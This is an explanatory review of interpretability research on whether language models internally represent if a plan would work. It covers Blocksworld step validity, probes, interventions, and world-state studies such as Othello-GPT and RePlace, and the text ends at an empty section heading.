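# Do language models internally represent whether a plan would work?

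## What would it mean for a model to represent that a plan works?

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. It can write a plan, which is a sequence of actions meant to lead from a starting situation to a goal, such as a travel itinerary or a set of steps for rearranging blocks. A plan can read well and still be impossible to carry out. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute internally, can examine the numbers inside the model while it processes a plan and test whether they differ between plans that would work and plans that would fail. The meaning of such a difference depends on what counts as working and on how much measuring these numbers can establish.

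### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, each of which revises them. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability methods, describe the standard design, the transformer, as a running sum. Leaving out some rescaling, the list for a token after layer ℓ is

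h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention update + MLP update

The attention update brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) update transforms each token's list separately. The list h(ℓ) is the token's hidden state at that layer, also called its activation, and *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) uses the two terms interchangeably. The model uses the last layer's hidden state to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again, so the model writes a plan one token at a time.

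### A small planning problem

Automated planning, a branch of computer science that dates from the 1960s, supplies exact definitions. *Introduction to AI Planning* (Aiello and Georgievski, 2024) describes a situation as a set of facts and an action a as three lists of facts: the preconditions pre(a), which must hold before the action can be carried out; the facts add(a), which it makes true; and the facts del(a), which it makes false. Step validity is the property that an action is allowed in the current situation s, meaning that s contains all of the action's preconditions (pre(a) ⊆ s). Carrying out the action produces the situation (s ∪ add(a)) ∖ del(a).

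Aiello and Georgievski use the word "plan" only for a sequence of steps that succeeds. Researchers who study language models also need a word for attempts that fail, so it is more convenient to call any attempt a plan, whether or not it succeeds. A plan is then feasible if each step is allowed when its turn comes and the last step reaches the goal within the given resources.

In Blocksworld, the field's standard toy problem, a hand moves blocks around on a table. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) gives the rules in plain English in its prompts. The hand holds one block at a time. It can pick a block up from the table or unstack it from another block only if the hand is empty and the block is clear, meaning that the block has nothing on top of it and is not in the hand. The hand can put a held block down on the table or stack it on a clear block.

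Suppose block A sits on block B, B and C stand on the table, and the goal is to have B on C. The plan "pick up B, stack B on C" fails at the first step because B can't be picked up while A is on top of it. It is still a natural plan to write, since it names the right block, destination and order. A plan that works is "unstack A from B, put A on the table, pick up B, stack B on C".

| Step | What must hold first | Situation afterwards |
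|---|---|---|
| Unstack A from B | Hand empty, A clear, A on B | A in the hand, B and C clear |
| Put down A | A in the hand | All three blocks on the table, hand empty |
| Pick up B | Hand empty, B clear, B on the table | B in the hand |
| Stack B on C | B in the hand, C clear | B on C, goal reached |

"Pick up B" appears in both plans, but it is forbidden as the first step and allowed as the third, so the wording of an action doesn't determine whether it is valid. To track step validity, a model would have to combine the action with the situation produced by the earlier steps.

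If the goal becomes "A on B and B on A", each half is easy to achieve, but the two together are impossible. The hand can lift a block only when nothing is on it, and nothing can be placed on a block while it is in the hand, so whichever block is placed last must have nothing on top of it. In planning terms, the goal is unreachable, meaning that no sequence of allowed actions leads to it. Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, built 100 impossible puzzles in a similar way, by adding a single condition of the form "x on y" to the goals of solvable ones. Adding a rule can also make a goal unreachable. Huang, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints*, use a puzzle almost identical to this one and add a sentence saying that no stack may ever be more than one block high, after which no plan exists.

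A third version keeps the original goal but allows only three actions. The blocks can still be arranged to meet the goal, and each step of the four-step plan is still legal when its turn comes, but the plan is one action over the limit. No shorter plan exists, because the hand must remove A, put it somewhere, lift B and place it. Aiello and Georgievski treat whether any plan exists and whether a plan of at most k steps exists as separate questions.

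With a budget, a single careless move can also put the goal out of reach. This can't happen without one, because every move in Blocksworld has an inverse. If the budget is four moves, unstacking A and then stacking it on C makes the plan fail. Both moves are allowed, but reaching the goal then takes four more and only two remain.

Checking one step only requires comparing a few facts, but deciding whether any plan exists can be far harder. For classical planning in general, both of Aiello and Georgievski's questions are PSPACE-complete, which means they are among the hardest problems a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. One pass through a model's layers performs a limited amount of computation, so we shouldn't expect it to answer these questions for every puzzle. These are worst-case results, and a puzzle with three blocks is easy, but they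 are a reason to expect a model to represent information about single steps differently from information about whole problems.

### Fluency, step validity, solvability and chance of success

Papers on this subject often conflate four properties. Fluency is how natural or probable a text is, and researchers measure it by the probability that the model gives its words. For example, *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (Emami, Qiang and Graf, 2026) scores an action by the average log probability of its tokens. Step validity is a property of an action in a particular situation. Solvability is whether a problem has a solution, regardless of who attempts it. The chance of success is the probability that a particular model will solve a particular problem. Some papers also call this probability solvability, although a puzzle can have a solution that a given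 model almost never finds.

The four come apart in ordinary cases.

| Case | Fluent text | Every step allowed | Problem solvable | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Pick up B, stack B on C" for the original puzzle | Yes | No | Yes | May be high, since another attempt can go right |
| The correct four-step plan, with nonsense words for the actions | No | Yes | Yes | Depends on the model |
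| "Unstack A from B, put down A" when the goal is A on B and B on A | Yes | Yes | No | Zero |
| A correct forty-step plan, written by planning software, for a puzzle with twenty blocks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Near zero for a weak model |

Valmeekam and colleagues use both ordinary Blocksworld and Mystery Blocksworld, which scrambles the vocabulary but keeps the puzzles logically identical. A further variant replaces the names with random strings.

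As the third row shows, the chance of finding a plan is zero for an unsolvable problem but can be anywhere between zero and one for a solvable one. Solvability and the chance of finding a plan will therefore tend to be correlated in any collection that mixes possible and impossible tasks, and a researcher who tries to measure one may end up measuring the other.

Whole plans can also fail in more than one way. *ACPBench* (Kokel, Katz et al., 2024), a set of test questions about planning, sorts action sequences into four kinds: those containing an improperly formed action, those that reach a forbidden step, those whose steps are all allowed but which miss the goal, and those that succeed. Its term "valid" excludes only the first kind, so a valid sequence can still contain a step that breaks the rules. Comparing numbers from different papers therefore requires checking what each paper labelled.

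### Reading hidden states with a probe

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a property from a language model's hidden states, without changing the model itself. For step validity, the probe computes a weighted sum, w·h + b, where h is the hidden state and w and b are learned, and converts the result into a probability that the step is allowed. A property is decodable if a probe can recover it from hidden states that the probe wasn't trained on.

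Emami and colleagues, for example, let a model write a plan and cut it off at a random step. They append each possible next action separately, whether or not the rules allow it, and run the model on each version. They then average the hidden states over the appended action's tokens and label each version using the puzzle's rules. They train one probe per layer on 80% of the examples and test it on the rest.

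How good a score is depends on the mix of cases. In the opening situation of the Blocksworld example there are 18 conceivable actions: three ways to pick up a block, three to put one down, six to stack and six to unstack. Only two are allowed, unstacking A from B and picking up C. A probe that answered "not allowed" every time would be right in 16 cases out of 18, an accuracy of 89%, without distinguishing anything. Emami and colleagues face the same imbalance and for that reason report F1, which combines precision (the share of actions marked "allowed" that really are) with recall (the share of allowed actions that the probe finds):

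F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The probe that always outputs "not allowed" gets an F1 of 0. A probe that correctly labels the two allowed actions but also wrongly labels "pick up B" as allowed has a precision of 2/3, a recall of 1, an F1 of 0.8 and an accuracy of 94%.

Both measures need a cut-off above which a score counts as "allowed", but AUROC does not. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. The example has 2 × 16 = 32 pairs of a positive and a negative case. If the probe's only mistake is ranking "pick up B" above "pick up C", the AUROC is 31/32, or about 0.97. All three scores look good even though that mistake is on the step that makes the fluent plan fail.

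### Changing hidden states to see what depends on them

A probe only observes. Interventions change the model's internal activity and record what happens to its output.

Researchers steer a model by adding a direction v to its hidden state, replacing h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. The direction can be the probe's weights, or the average hidden state for allowed steps minus the average for forbidden ones. If that direction controls which action the model chooses, adding it when the model is about to begin its plan with "pick up B" should make that first step more probable.

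Ablation removes part of the activity or sets it to zero. One form, amnesic probing, deletes just the part of the hidden state that lies along the probe's direction:

h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

If the model depends on that information, it should afterwards confuse allowed and forbidden steps more often.

Activation patching copies hidden states from one run of a model into another. In a second version of the puzzle, A stands on the table beside B, so "pick up B" is a correct first step. A researcher runs the model on this version, saves some of its hidden states, and inserts them at the matching places while the model works on the original. If the model then starts with "pick up B", the copied states carried something that determines its first move. Repeating this layer by layer and token by token shows which states have this effect.

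Each method can mislead. Barez and colleagues point out that a steering vector may disturb several features at once, so a change in behaviour is evidence of influence but does not explain the mechanism. Deleting a direction may leave behaviour unchanged because the model holds the same information elsewhere, or make it worse because any deletion does damage. The original work on amnesic probing controlled for this damage by removing the same number of random directions, as *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes.

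### Four claims and the evidence for each

The weakest claim a study can make is that information about feasibility is decodable, which requires only a probe that beats chance on new examples. The description of a Blocksworld puzzle already determines which steps are allowed, so any internal state that preserves the text also preserves the answer in some form. A large enough classifier could read the positions of the blocks from that state and apply the rules itself. Barez and colleagues distinguish between what can be computed from a hidden state and what is encoded in it. This is why researchers keep probes simple. If a weighted sum is enough to recover the answer, the model probably did most of the computation before the probe was applied. A simple probe's failure proves little, since the information may be there in a form that a weighted sum cannot pick up.

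A stronger claim is that the decodable information is more than a surface cue. If researchers make impossible puzzles by adding a goal condition to solvable ones, every impossible puzzle has one more condition than its solvable partner, and a probe could score perfectly just by detecting the length of the goal. Such cues are common in planning data, where failed plans may be shorter, oddly worded or unlike anything in the model's training text. To rule them out, researchers need comparisons such as text baselines, which use only the words or their length, and control tests in which relying on the cue gives the wrong answer.

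The claim that the model uses the information is causal. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, explains that researchers train a probe after the model and separately from it, so its score describes the hidden states but does not show whether the model's own predictions use the same property. A hidden state can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses, and models can fail to act on information that a probe decodes from them. *Use and usability* (2026), a comparison of how several sciences use the word "representation", makes the general point that information matters little if it cannot reach the processes that would need it. In a transformer, for example, the last layer's hidden state for one token affects only the choice of the next token. If information that a plan would fail first became decodable there, it could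 affect the rest of the plan only through that next token. Evidence of use has to come from interventions that shift the model's choices in the predicted direction, with controls for general damage to the model.

Philosophers have asked what else the word "represent" requires. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses Harding's three criteria: a pattern of activity carries information about a property, the system uses this information for its task, and the pattern can be wrong. The paper rejects the third as unnecessary, but it is useful for plans because it helps distinguish two faults that could lead a model to write "pick up B" in the example. The model's hidden states may wrongly encode B as clear, or they may correctly encode that A is in the way without this information affecting the action. The text is the same in both cases, but a developer would have to fix a different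 problem in each.

The last claim is that the model reports the information, for instance by answering "this cannot be done" when asked to put A on B and B on A. Researchers can test this by comparing, case by case, what they decode from the hidden states with the model's answer. There is a report gap when the hidden states, or the model's reply to a separate question, show information that the answer omits or contradicts. Even if the decoded information and the answer agree, the model may have called a goal impossible because the request resembles familiar trick questions, without using the internal signal that the probe found. Only an intervention on that signal can show whether the answer depends on it. A model might also use information without reporting it, for example by reliably avoiding forbidden steps but still answering, when a user asks, that a plan containing one would work.

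## Do models keep track of the situation a plan acts on?

In the three-block puzzle, the rules allow "pick up B" only once A is off it, so a model can judge that step only if its hidden states reflect what the earlier steps changed. The plan's text doesn't state that "unstack A from B" leaves B clear, so the model has to infer this from the rules. From 2021 on, researchers looked for facts of this kind inside language models, first in short texts and board games and later in pretrained models acting as agents.

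### How to build a world-state probe

A world-state probe works like the step-validity probe described earlier, but its labels are facts about the current situation. Researchers usually build one as follows.

1. They generate many starting situations and action sequences, and a simulator applies the rules. After "unstack A from B, put down A", its list of facts includes "B is clear" and "the hand is empty".
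2. They run the model on the text and save its hidden states at chosen tokens, such as the last token of "put down A".
3. They label the saved states with the simulator's facts: "B is clear" is true, "A is on B" is false.
4. They train a classifier on some of the sequences and test it on the rest.

A probe's high score can be misleading because most actions leave most facts unchanged. Moving A doesn't change where C is, so a predictor that copies the starting situation will get C right. Researchers therefore compare the probe with this "no change" predictor, and with the same probe applied to a network with random weights, which has learned nothing but still retains some information about the input words.

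### From beakers to an Othello board

In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021), Li, Nye and Andreas probed BART and T5, pretrained models whose encoders read a whole text in both directions. They used two datasets. In Alchemy, each text describes the contents of several beakers, followed by instructions to drain, pour or mix them. In TextWorld, a player moves through rooms, opens containers and picks things up. They fine-tuned the models to continue these texts, then froze the models' weights and trained linear probes.

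The probe on T5 got every fact right for 75.5% of the beakers in Alchemy, compared with 62.7% for the "no change" predictor and 64.9% for the best random network. In TextWorld, it got every fact right for 96.9% of objects and pairs of objects, compared with 74.1% and 74.5% for the same two baselines. It recovered the complete situation much less often, in 14.3% of Alchemy cases and 53.8% of TextWorld cases. This stricter count matters for judging plans because a fact the probe gets wrong may be the one that makes a step impossible.

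They also tested whether the models used this information. They wrote two texts with the same starting contents, one that emptied the first beaker and one that emptied the second. Then they copied the hidden states for the second beaker from the run that emptied it into the other run, producing a combination that neither text described, with both beakers empty. After this edit, 75% of T5's next instructions were possible with both beakers empty, compared with 38% and 29% for the two unedited runs.

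Othello offered a cleaner test because a list of moves never describes the board. Players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. One move can therefore change many squares besides the one played. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves, giving it only the names of the squares played. Its top choice for the next move was illegal in 0.01% of cases, compared with 93.29% before training. Another copy, trained on games that used only three of the four possible opening moves, had an error rate of 0.02%, so memorised games can't explain the result.

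Linear probes for whether a square was black, white or empty got at least 20% of squares wrong, not much better than on an untrained network. A probe with one extra layer got only 1.7% wrong at the trained network's best layer, but about 26% wrong on the untrained network. If the larger probe had been working out the board from the moves by itself, it would probably have done better on the untrained network too.

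The researchers then edited the model's internal board by adjusting its hidden states until the probe's output for one square changed, say from white to black. This alters which moves are legal. They compared the N legal moves on the edited board with the model's N most probable moves, and counted as errors both the illegal moves it included and the legal ones it missed. The average error fell from 2.68 without the edit to 0.12 with it. On boards that no legal game can produce, it fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The model's moves therefore depended on the board it represented, even in positions that did not occur in its training.

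In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found out why linear probes had failed. The hidden states encode whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. A black disc is therefore "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, so a single weighted sum can't identify its colour on both turns. A linear probe trained with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty" reached 99.6% accuracy, up from about 75% with colour labels. Simple steering along the probe's directions also changed the model's moves. The average error was 0.10 after flipping a disc and 0.02 after erasing one, compared with about 2.7 without steering.

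A further linear probe could read from Othello-GPT's hidden states which discs the latest move had flipped, with an F1 of up to 0.97. The hidden states therefore carried the change as well as the resulting board, and that change resembles the lists of facts that a planning action adds and deletes. But from about the middle of the game, the correct set of legal moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the complete board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler rules may be enough to find legal moves once few squares are empty. Editing the model's internal board still changed its late moves, so it probably uses several mechanisms together.

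Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models, including versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, on Othello and found similar board features in all of them, so the result is not limited to one small network. But Othello is a closed game with fixed rules, and *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), a philosophical review, cautions that the result does not guarantee that models track an open-ended, noisy world.

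### Which facts a model keeps

These Othello probes are also hard to interpret because the legal moves nearly determine the board. A model that represents only what its task requires will therefore look much like one that represents the whole board. *Do LLMs Build World Representations?* (Li, Cao and Cheung, 2024) introduces a planning task in which the two kinds of representation differ.

In this task, called RePlace, the prompt lists what several containers hold now and what each should hold at the end. The model directs an agent that can move one step, grab an object from the container beside it or put down an object it is carrying. One version, Gripper, has a row of containers and takes two to six actions to solve. The other, Cook, has ingredients in a 2 × 3 grid of rooms.

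The researchers sorted facts by what a planner could do with them. Predicting the effects of any action requires the location of every object. Comparing actions by their value, meaning the expected final outcome of taking an action and then continuing, requires less. In symbols, a simplified description φ preserves action values Q* if

φ(s₁) = φ(s₂) implies Q*(s₁, a) = Q*(s₂, a) for every action a

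so that two situations may share a description whenever every action is equally good in both. Choosing only the best next action requires still less: which object to handle and where it is.

The team tested Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models with two worked examples in the prompt, and again after fine-tuning on 10,000 solved problems. They probed the last hidden state before the next action with small two-layer networks and rescaled each score so that 0 is chance and 100 is perfect:

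recovery rate = 100 × max(score − chance, 0) / (1 − chance)

On Gripper, fine-tuning raised the share of problems that Llama 2 13B solved from 3% to 88%. The recovery rates changed very unevenly.

| Fact | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Names of the containers | 21 | 18 |
| Current contents of every container | 4 | 8 |
| Objects the agent holds | 32 | 29 |
| Agent's position | 17 | 98 |
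| Objects within reach | 44 | 91 |
| Containers still to visit | 0 | 59 |
| Next object to handle | 12 | 80 |
| Direction of that object | 18 | 92 |

The other fine-tuned models and the Cook version show the same pattern. Fine-tuning mostly strengthened the representation of facts that help finish the task. The objects in the agent's hands are an exception, since the probe recovered them poorly even though the agent must hold an object to put it down.

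Two further experiments tested this interpretation. In the first, the researchers fine-tuned another copy of the model on a version of the task in which objects had to end up in particular colours. The recovery score for whether a nearby object was *not* a given colour rose from 0 to 38, but the score for the objects' colours in general reached only 2. In the second, they fine-tuned Llama 3 on plans containing random detours, which might have encouraged it to represent the situation more completely. The average recovery score for the facts needed to predict any action's effects fell from 31 to 27.

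"Not kept" here means missing from the last hidden state, not from the whole model. A probe at the tokens that name the objects recovered their locations at a rate of 96, and later layers and tokens can fetch such information through attention. These probes also don't show that the model uses what they recover. The selectivity is still a problem for judging plans, because a model may represent what its own next action requires but lack a fact that somebody else's plan depends on.

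### Legal moves from an incoherent map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, ask whether the usual tests are strict enough. They describe a version of Connect-4 with seven columns that each hold 1,000 discs, in which play continues until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random moves legally in more than 99% of situations without storing anything about the board.

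Their own tests compare which continuations a model accepts after different histories. A model accepts a continuation if every token in the continuation has a probability above a threshold under the model, which is 1% in the main navigation tests.

The compression test uses two histories that end in the same situation. In Blocksworld, picking up block C and putting it back leaves the puzzle as it was, so the same plans should be possible before and after. The model fails if it accepts a continuation after one history and rejects it after the other.

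The distinction test uses pairs of histories that end in different situations. The researchers find the shortest continuations that are legal in only one of the two situations. Recall is the share of these continuations that the model correctly treats as legal in one situation and illegal in the other. Precision is the share of the distinctions the model makes that are correct.

They applied both tests to transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan, without seeing a map. One model learned from shortest routes, one from shortest routes with simulated variation in traffic, and one from random routes.

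| Training routes | Legal next turns | Location read by a linear probe | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, varied traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The shortest-route model found the true shortest path for 97% of new trips, but it usually treated two routes to the same place as if they led to different places. Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed a street map from the random-route model's directions, and the map contained flyovers that don't exist and streets with impossible orientations. Correct directions with random errors added at the model's error rate produced a much more accurate map, so occasional errors can't account for the result.

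A model that tracks its location could still score low on these tests. If it was trained on shortest routes, it should give a legal but pointless turn a low probability, and the test counts that as rejecting the turn. This explanation fits the results on detours less well. The researchers sometimes replaced the model's chosen turn with the legal turn it ranked lowest, making sure the destination could still be reached. Replacing 1% of turns cut the shortest-route model's valid trips from 99% to 66%, and replacing 10% cut them to 6%. Although the probe could read the model's location on ordinary trips, the model could not reliably continue from an unexpected place.

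Random training data helped here, although random detours didn't help in RePlace, perhaps because the experiments differ greatly. The experiment here trained a network from scratch on 91 million random routes and examined its outputs, while RePlace fine-tuned a pretrained model and examined a hidden state. In Othello, the model trained on random games also did well on Vafa and colleagues' tests, but one trained on championship games did badly and failed as soon as they introduced detours. The board-editing results above come mostly from the random-game model, so they show what training on varied situations can produce. Training on ordinary text may not produce the same results.

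General-purpose models showed the same mismatch in puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4 answered every fully specified puzzle correctly but had a compression precision of 0.21, and the eight models tested ranged from 0.08 to 0.53. These models are old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones, but the mismatch matters for probing generally. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) warns that probes can wrongly suggest a sound world model. It proposes testing models on adversarial sequences instead, which doesn't require a sensitive probability threshold.

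### Maps inside pretrained models and agents

More recent experiments examine the internals of general models rather than models trained on a single game. Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, studied 11 open models with up to about 70 billion parameters. They gave each model short descriptions such as "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol". They then replaced the hidden states at the first "Beth" with those for "Eve" from a different family with the same structure. The models then answered as if Eve were Alice's daughter and Carol's mother, so the swap changed the name but kept the family structure.

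The models mostly stored relations as separate pairs and combined them when a question required it. If a model stored a stack of blocks this way, it would hold "A is on B" and "B is on C" as two links and would still have to work out that C is beneath both A and B. The experiment doesn't show whether a model updates its links after an action, because nothing in these families changes.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) probed an agent as it moved through grids of 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares towards a goal, choosing one step at a time. The agent was GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The probe took one of the model's hidden states and a square's coordinates, and predicted whether that square held the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. The researchers call the combined predictions for all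 squares a cognitive map.

A two-layer probe classified around 70% of squares correctly. Its best result was 75.7%, on 11 × 11 grids, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. The two-layer probe marked several squares around the true location as the agent or the goal, and it was less reliable on walls. Its best single guess for the agent or the goal was on average less than two squares away, but an error of even one square can put a wall on the wrong side of the agent. After the model had written out its reasoning, accuracy fell from 75% to 60%, perhaps because its hidden states now encoded the next move more than the surroundings.

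The decoded maps also help explain some of the agent's mistakes. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the true grid would have been right on the decoded one. Some of these matches will be due to chance, since two of the four directions are often equally good in open space. The causal evidence that the agent uses these maps is weak. Arghal and colleagues copied in hidden states from grids where the agent or goal was elsewhere. This changed the agent's moves only when they did it at all layers at once, and only at the grid's tokens or just before the action. Single-layer changes at the kind of tokens where the probes had decoded the map had no effect.

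This agent didn't have to remember anything, because its prompt always showed the full grid. The researchers chose that setup partly because agents that could see only part of a grid, including ones built on frontier models, did badly and often retraced their steps. Following a written plan is more like seeing only part of the grid, since the text gives the starting situation once and the model has to infer the rest. *Tracking World States with Language Models* (2025), which scored outputs rather than hidden states, found that models lose track of chess positions over long sequences. In Blocksworld, Emami and colleagues could read perfectly whether the hand was empty but only poorly which block was on which.

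### Quantities that a plan uses up

A plan can also fail because money, fuel or time runs out. Tracking these resources differs from tracking positions because the model has to keep a running total that each action reduces.

Alchemy comes close to testing whether models track a resource as it is used up. Each beaker holds up to four units of liquid, and draining it uses up its contents. But the probe had to get both amount and colour right, so its score of 75.5% doesn't measure subtraction separately. Arghal and colleagues trained a decoder that roughly estimated how many steps the agent's route would take, though it usually missed the exact number. In RePlace, the amount of work left depends largely on which containers are still to be visited, and the recovery rate for those containers was 59 in the fine-tuned Llama 2 13B.

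The last two results concern the work left to do, but when moves are limited, a model must also track how many remain. In the Blocksworld puzzle with a limit of four moves, a model could represent the position of every block correctly and still miss that stacking A on C leaves too few moves to reach the goal. A direct test would vary the number of moves remaining while keeping the blocks and the goal the same, and check whether a probe could detect that number.

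### What tracking leaves undecided

A model can sometimes reject a plan without working through its steps, for example when the first step is illegal. In general, though, it needs to represent the facts the plan relies on, including how earlier steps change them. The late Othello moves and the RePlace results suggest that it doesn't need to represent the whole situation.

Even with a perfect record of the situation, a model must still compare it with each action's preconditions, the goal and the budget to determine whether the plan works. If the goal is to have A on B and B on A, a model can track every move correctly, from one legal arrangement to the next, without encountering any fact that shows the goal is impossible. Whether a goal is impossible depends on every arrangement the hand could produce, including those the plan doesn't visit.

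## Do models represent whether a step is allowed and a goal reachable?

Two studies from 2026 probed hidden states for whether a step is allowed or a goal is reachable, rather than for individual facts. Emami and colleagues tested single steps, while Huang, Zhang and colleagues, in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, mixed questions about steps with questions about reachability. One study's results are considerably stronger than the other's.

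### Models trained on three kinds of plans

Emami and colleagues started from Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model with about nine billion parameters. They fine-tuned separate copies on plans for Blocksworld puzzles with three to five blocks, and on plans for a simplified version of Logistics, in which one airplane carries three or four packages between cities. Every step in the training plans was legal. The copies differed in where the plans came from:

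- Optimal plans came from a standard planning program, which the researchers ran on random puzzles. These plans contain few or no wasted moves.
- Random-walk plans came from a simulator that made two to five random legal moves. Whatever situation it ended in became the goal.
- "Random walk++" plans came from the same kind of simulator, except that it never returned to a situation it had already visited. Ordinary random walks often pick up a block and put it straight back, so they explore few situations.

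The three datasets were the same size, each with about 22,000 plans for Blocksworld and 16,000 for Logistics. On new puzzles with the same numbers of blocks or packages, the fine-tuned models wrote legal plans that reached the goal about 99% of the time.

For the probes, the researchers appended every possible next action to the opening part of each successful plan. After "unstack A from B" in the three-block puzzle, this gives 18 versions of the text, three of which end in a legal action because the hand can put A on the table, on B or on C. From the middle layers upwards, linear probes separated legal from illegal actions with an F1 of about 1.0, in both domains and for all three kinds of training data. Training some copies to write out the new situation after every action did not significantly change this score.

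A simple shortcut wouldn't produce such a score. Suppose a probe could detect only whether the hand is empty. At the start of the three-block puzzle, it would rule out every "put down" and "stack" action and accept the other nine, two of which are legal. Its precision would be 2/9 and its recall 1, for an F1 of 0.36.

Probes for individual facts were less consistent. They were perfect for the empty hand but poor for which block was on which, even though "unstack A from B" is legal only if A is on B. One explanation is that the legality probe requires less information. To process "unstack A from B", the model needs only the facts about A and B, but the researchers tested the same hidden states for every pair of blocks in the puzzle. Emami and colleagues suggest that unbalanced labels may also have contributed to the low scores. A particular block is rarely on another particular block, whereas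 the hand is empty about half the time.

### Why a weighted sum is informative here

A linear probe can succeed at this task only if the model has already combined the action with the situation. To see why, take one situation in which A is on B and another in which B is on A. "Unstack A from B" is legal only in the first, and "unstack B from A" only in the second. If the hidden state merely stored the situation s and the action a side by side, the probe's score would be a sum, f(s) + g(a). But then

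[f(s₁) + g(a₁)] + [f(s₂) + g(a₂)] = [f(s₁) + g(a₂)] + [f(s₂) + g(a₁)]

The left side is the sum of the scores for the two legal combinations, and the right side is the sum for the two illegal ones. Because the sums are equal, no cut-off can separate both legal combinations from both illegal ones. *Learning When to Abort in Transformer Planning* (Feng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) proves this for steps between the nodes of a graph, and the same argument covers Blocksworld.

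So the near-perfect probes detected something the network had computed from the action and the situation together. This doesn't show that the network had learned to compute it, because even a network with random weights mixes its inputs to some degree, and Emami and colleagues don't report probing one.

### What the validity probes leave open

These probes are also applied only after the model has processed the whole action, because their input includes the hidden state at the action's closing bracket. The result therefore shows that information about legality is available after the model has read "pick up B", but not that it was available when the model was choosing what to write, which is when it would prevent the mistake.

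Emami and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on legal plans enables models to encode whether a step is valid, but they report no probe on Gemma before fine-tuning, so the original model may have encoded it just as well. *What's the Plan?* (2024) found that language models without such training struggled to describe situations and identify allowed actions, and *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) found that agents built on more recent models still often ignore preconditions. But both findings are about outputs, and a model can give wrong answers about validity even if a probe could recover the right ones, so only a probe on the untuned model would show what fine-tuning added.

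The researchers also divided their examples at random between training and test sets, and they don't report keeping all the examples from one plan in the same set. Each Blocksworld plan supplied roughly 20 to 50 examples that shared the same puzzle and earlier steps, so a probe could have seen most of the actions for a test puzzle, with their labels, during training. Different plans also overlap, since three blocks can stand in only 13 arrangements. A split by situation would be a much better test of whether the probe generalises.

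### Legal moves that a model wouldn't choose

Emami and colleagues also tried to tell from the model's output whether a step was valid. They ranked all the candidate next actions by the average log probability of their tokens and counted the plans in which every legal action ranked above every illegal one.

| Training data | Blocksworld | Logistics |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 80% | 82% |
| Random walk++ | 36% | 33% |
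| Optimal plans | 9% | 4% |

The models trained on optimal plans scored lowest here, although the probes did about equally well on all three. The researchers take this as a sign that a model's hidden states can contain more information about validity than its output shows.

A less dramatic explanation is that training on efficient plans teaches a model to give legal but pointless moves a low probability. This may also apply to the models trained on shortest routes through Manhattan. At the start of the three-block puzzle, a model trained on efficient plans may well rank the legal but useless "pick up C" below "pick up B", which is illegal but at least involves the block that has to move. Ranking one illegal move above a legal one makes the whole plan count as a failure. Random walks contain many useless legal moves, so training on them should teach a model to rank all legal moves highly.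 The researchers didn't ask the models whether each action was allowed, so they couldn't have found a report gap.

The models trained on optimal plans gave negligible probability both to illegal actions and to legal actions they hadn't chosen, yet the probes could still distinguish the two. The probes must therefore have detected something other than the probability the model gave an action.

Emami and colleagues then gave the models 261 larger Blocksworld puzzles, with six to ten blocks.

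| Training data | Goal reached, 6 blocks | Goal reached, 10 blocks | All steps legal, 6 blocks | All steps legal, 10 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 0% | 0% | 72% | 58% |
| Random walk++ | 53% | 0% | 53% | 4% |
| Optimal plans | 59% | 6% | 64% | 10% |

The model trained on random walks wrote mostly legal plans but never reached a goal, which shows that valid steps don't guarantee success. Its token probabilities also stopped separating legal from illegal actions on these puzzles, but the validity probes still scored well for all three models. Those scores would be strong evidence of a general representation if the researchers trained the probes on small puzzles and applied them unchanged to large ones, but they don't say whether they did this or trained new probes.

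### Teaching a network to flag an illegal step

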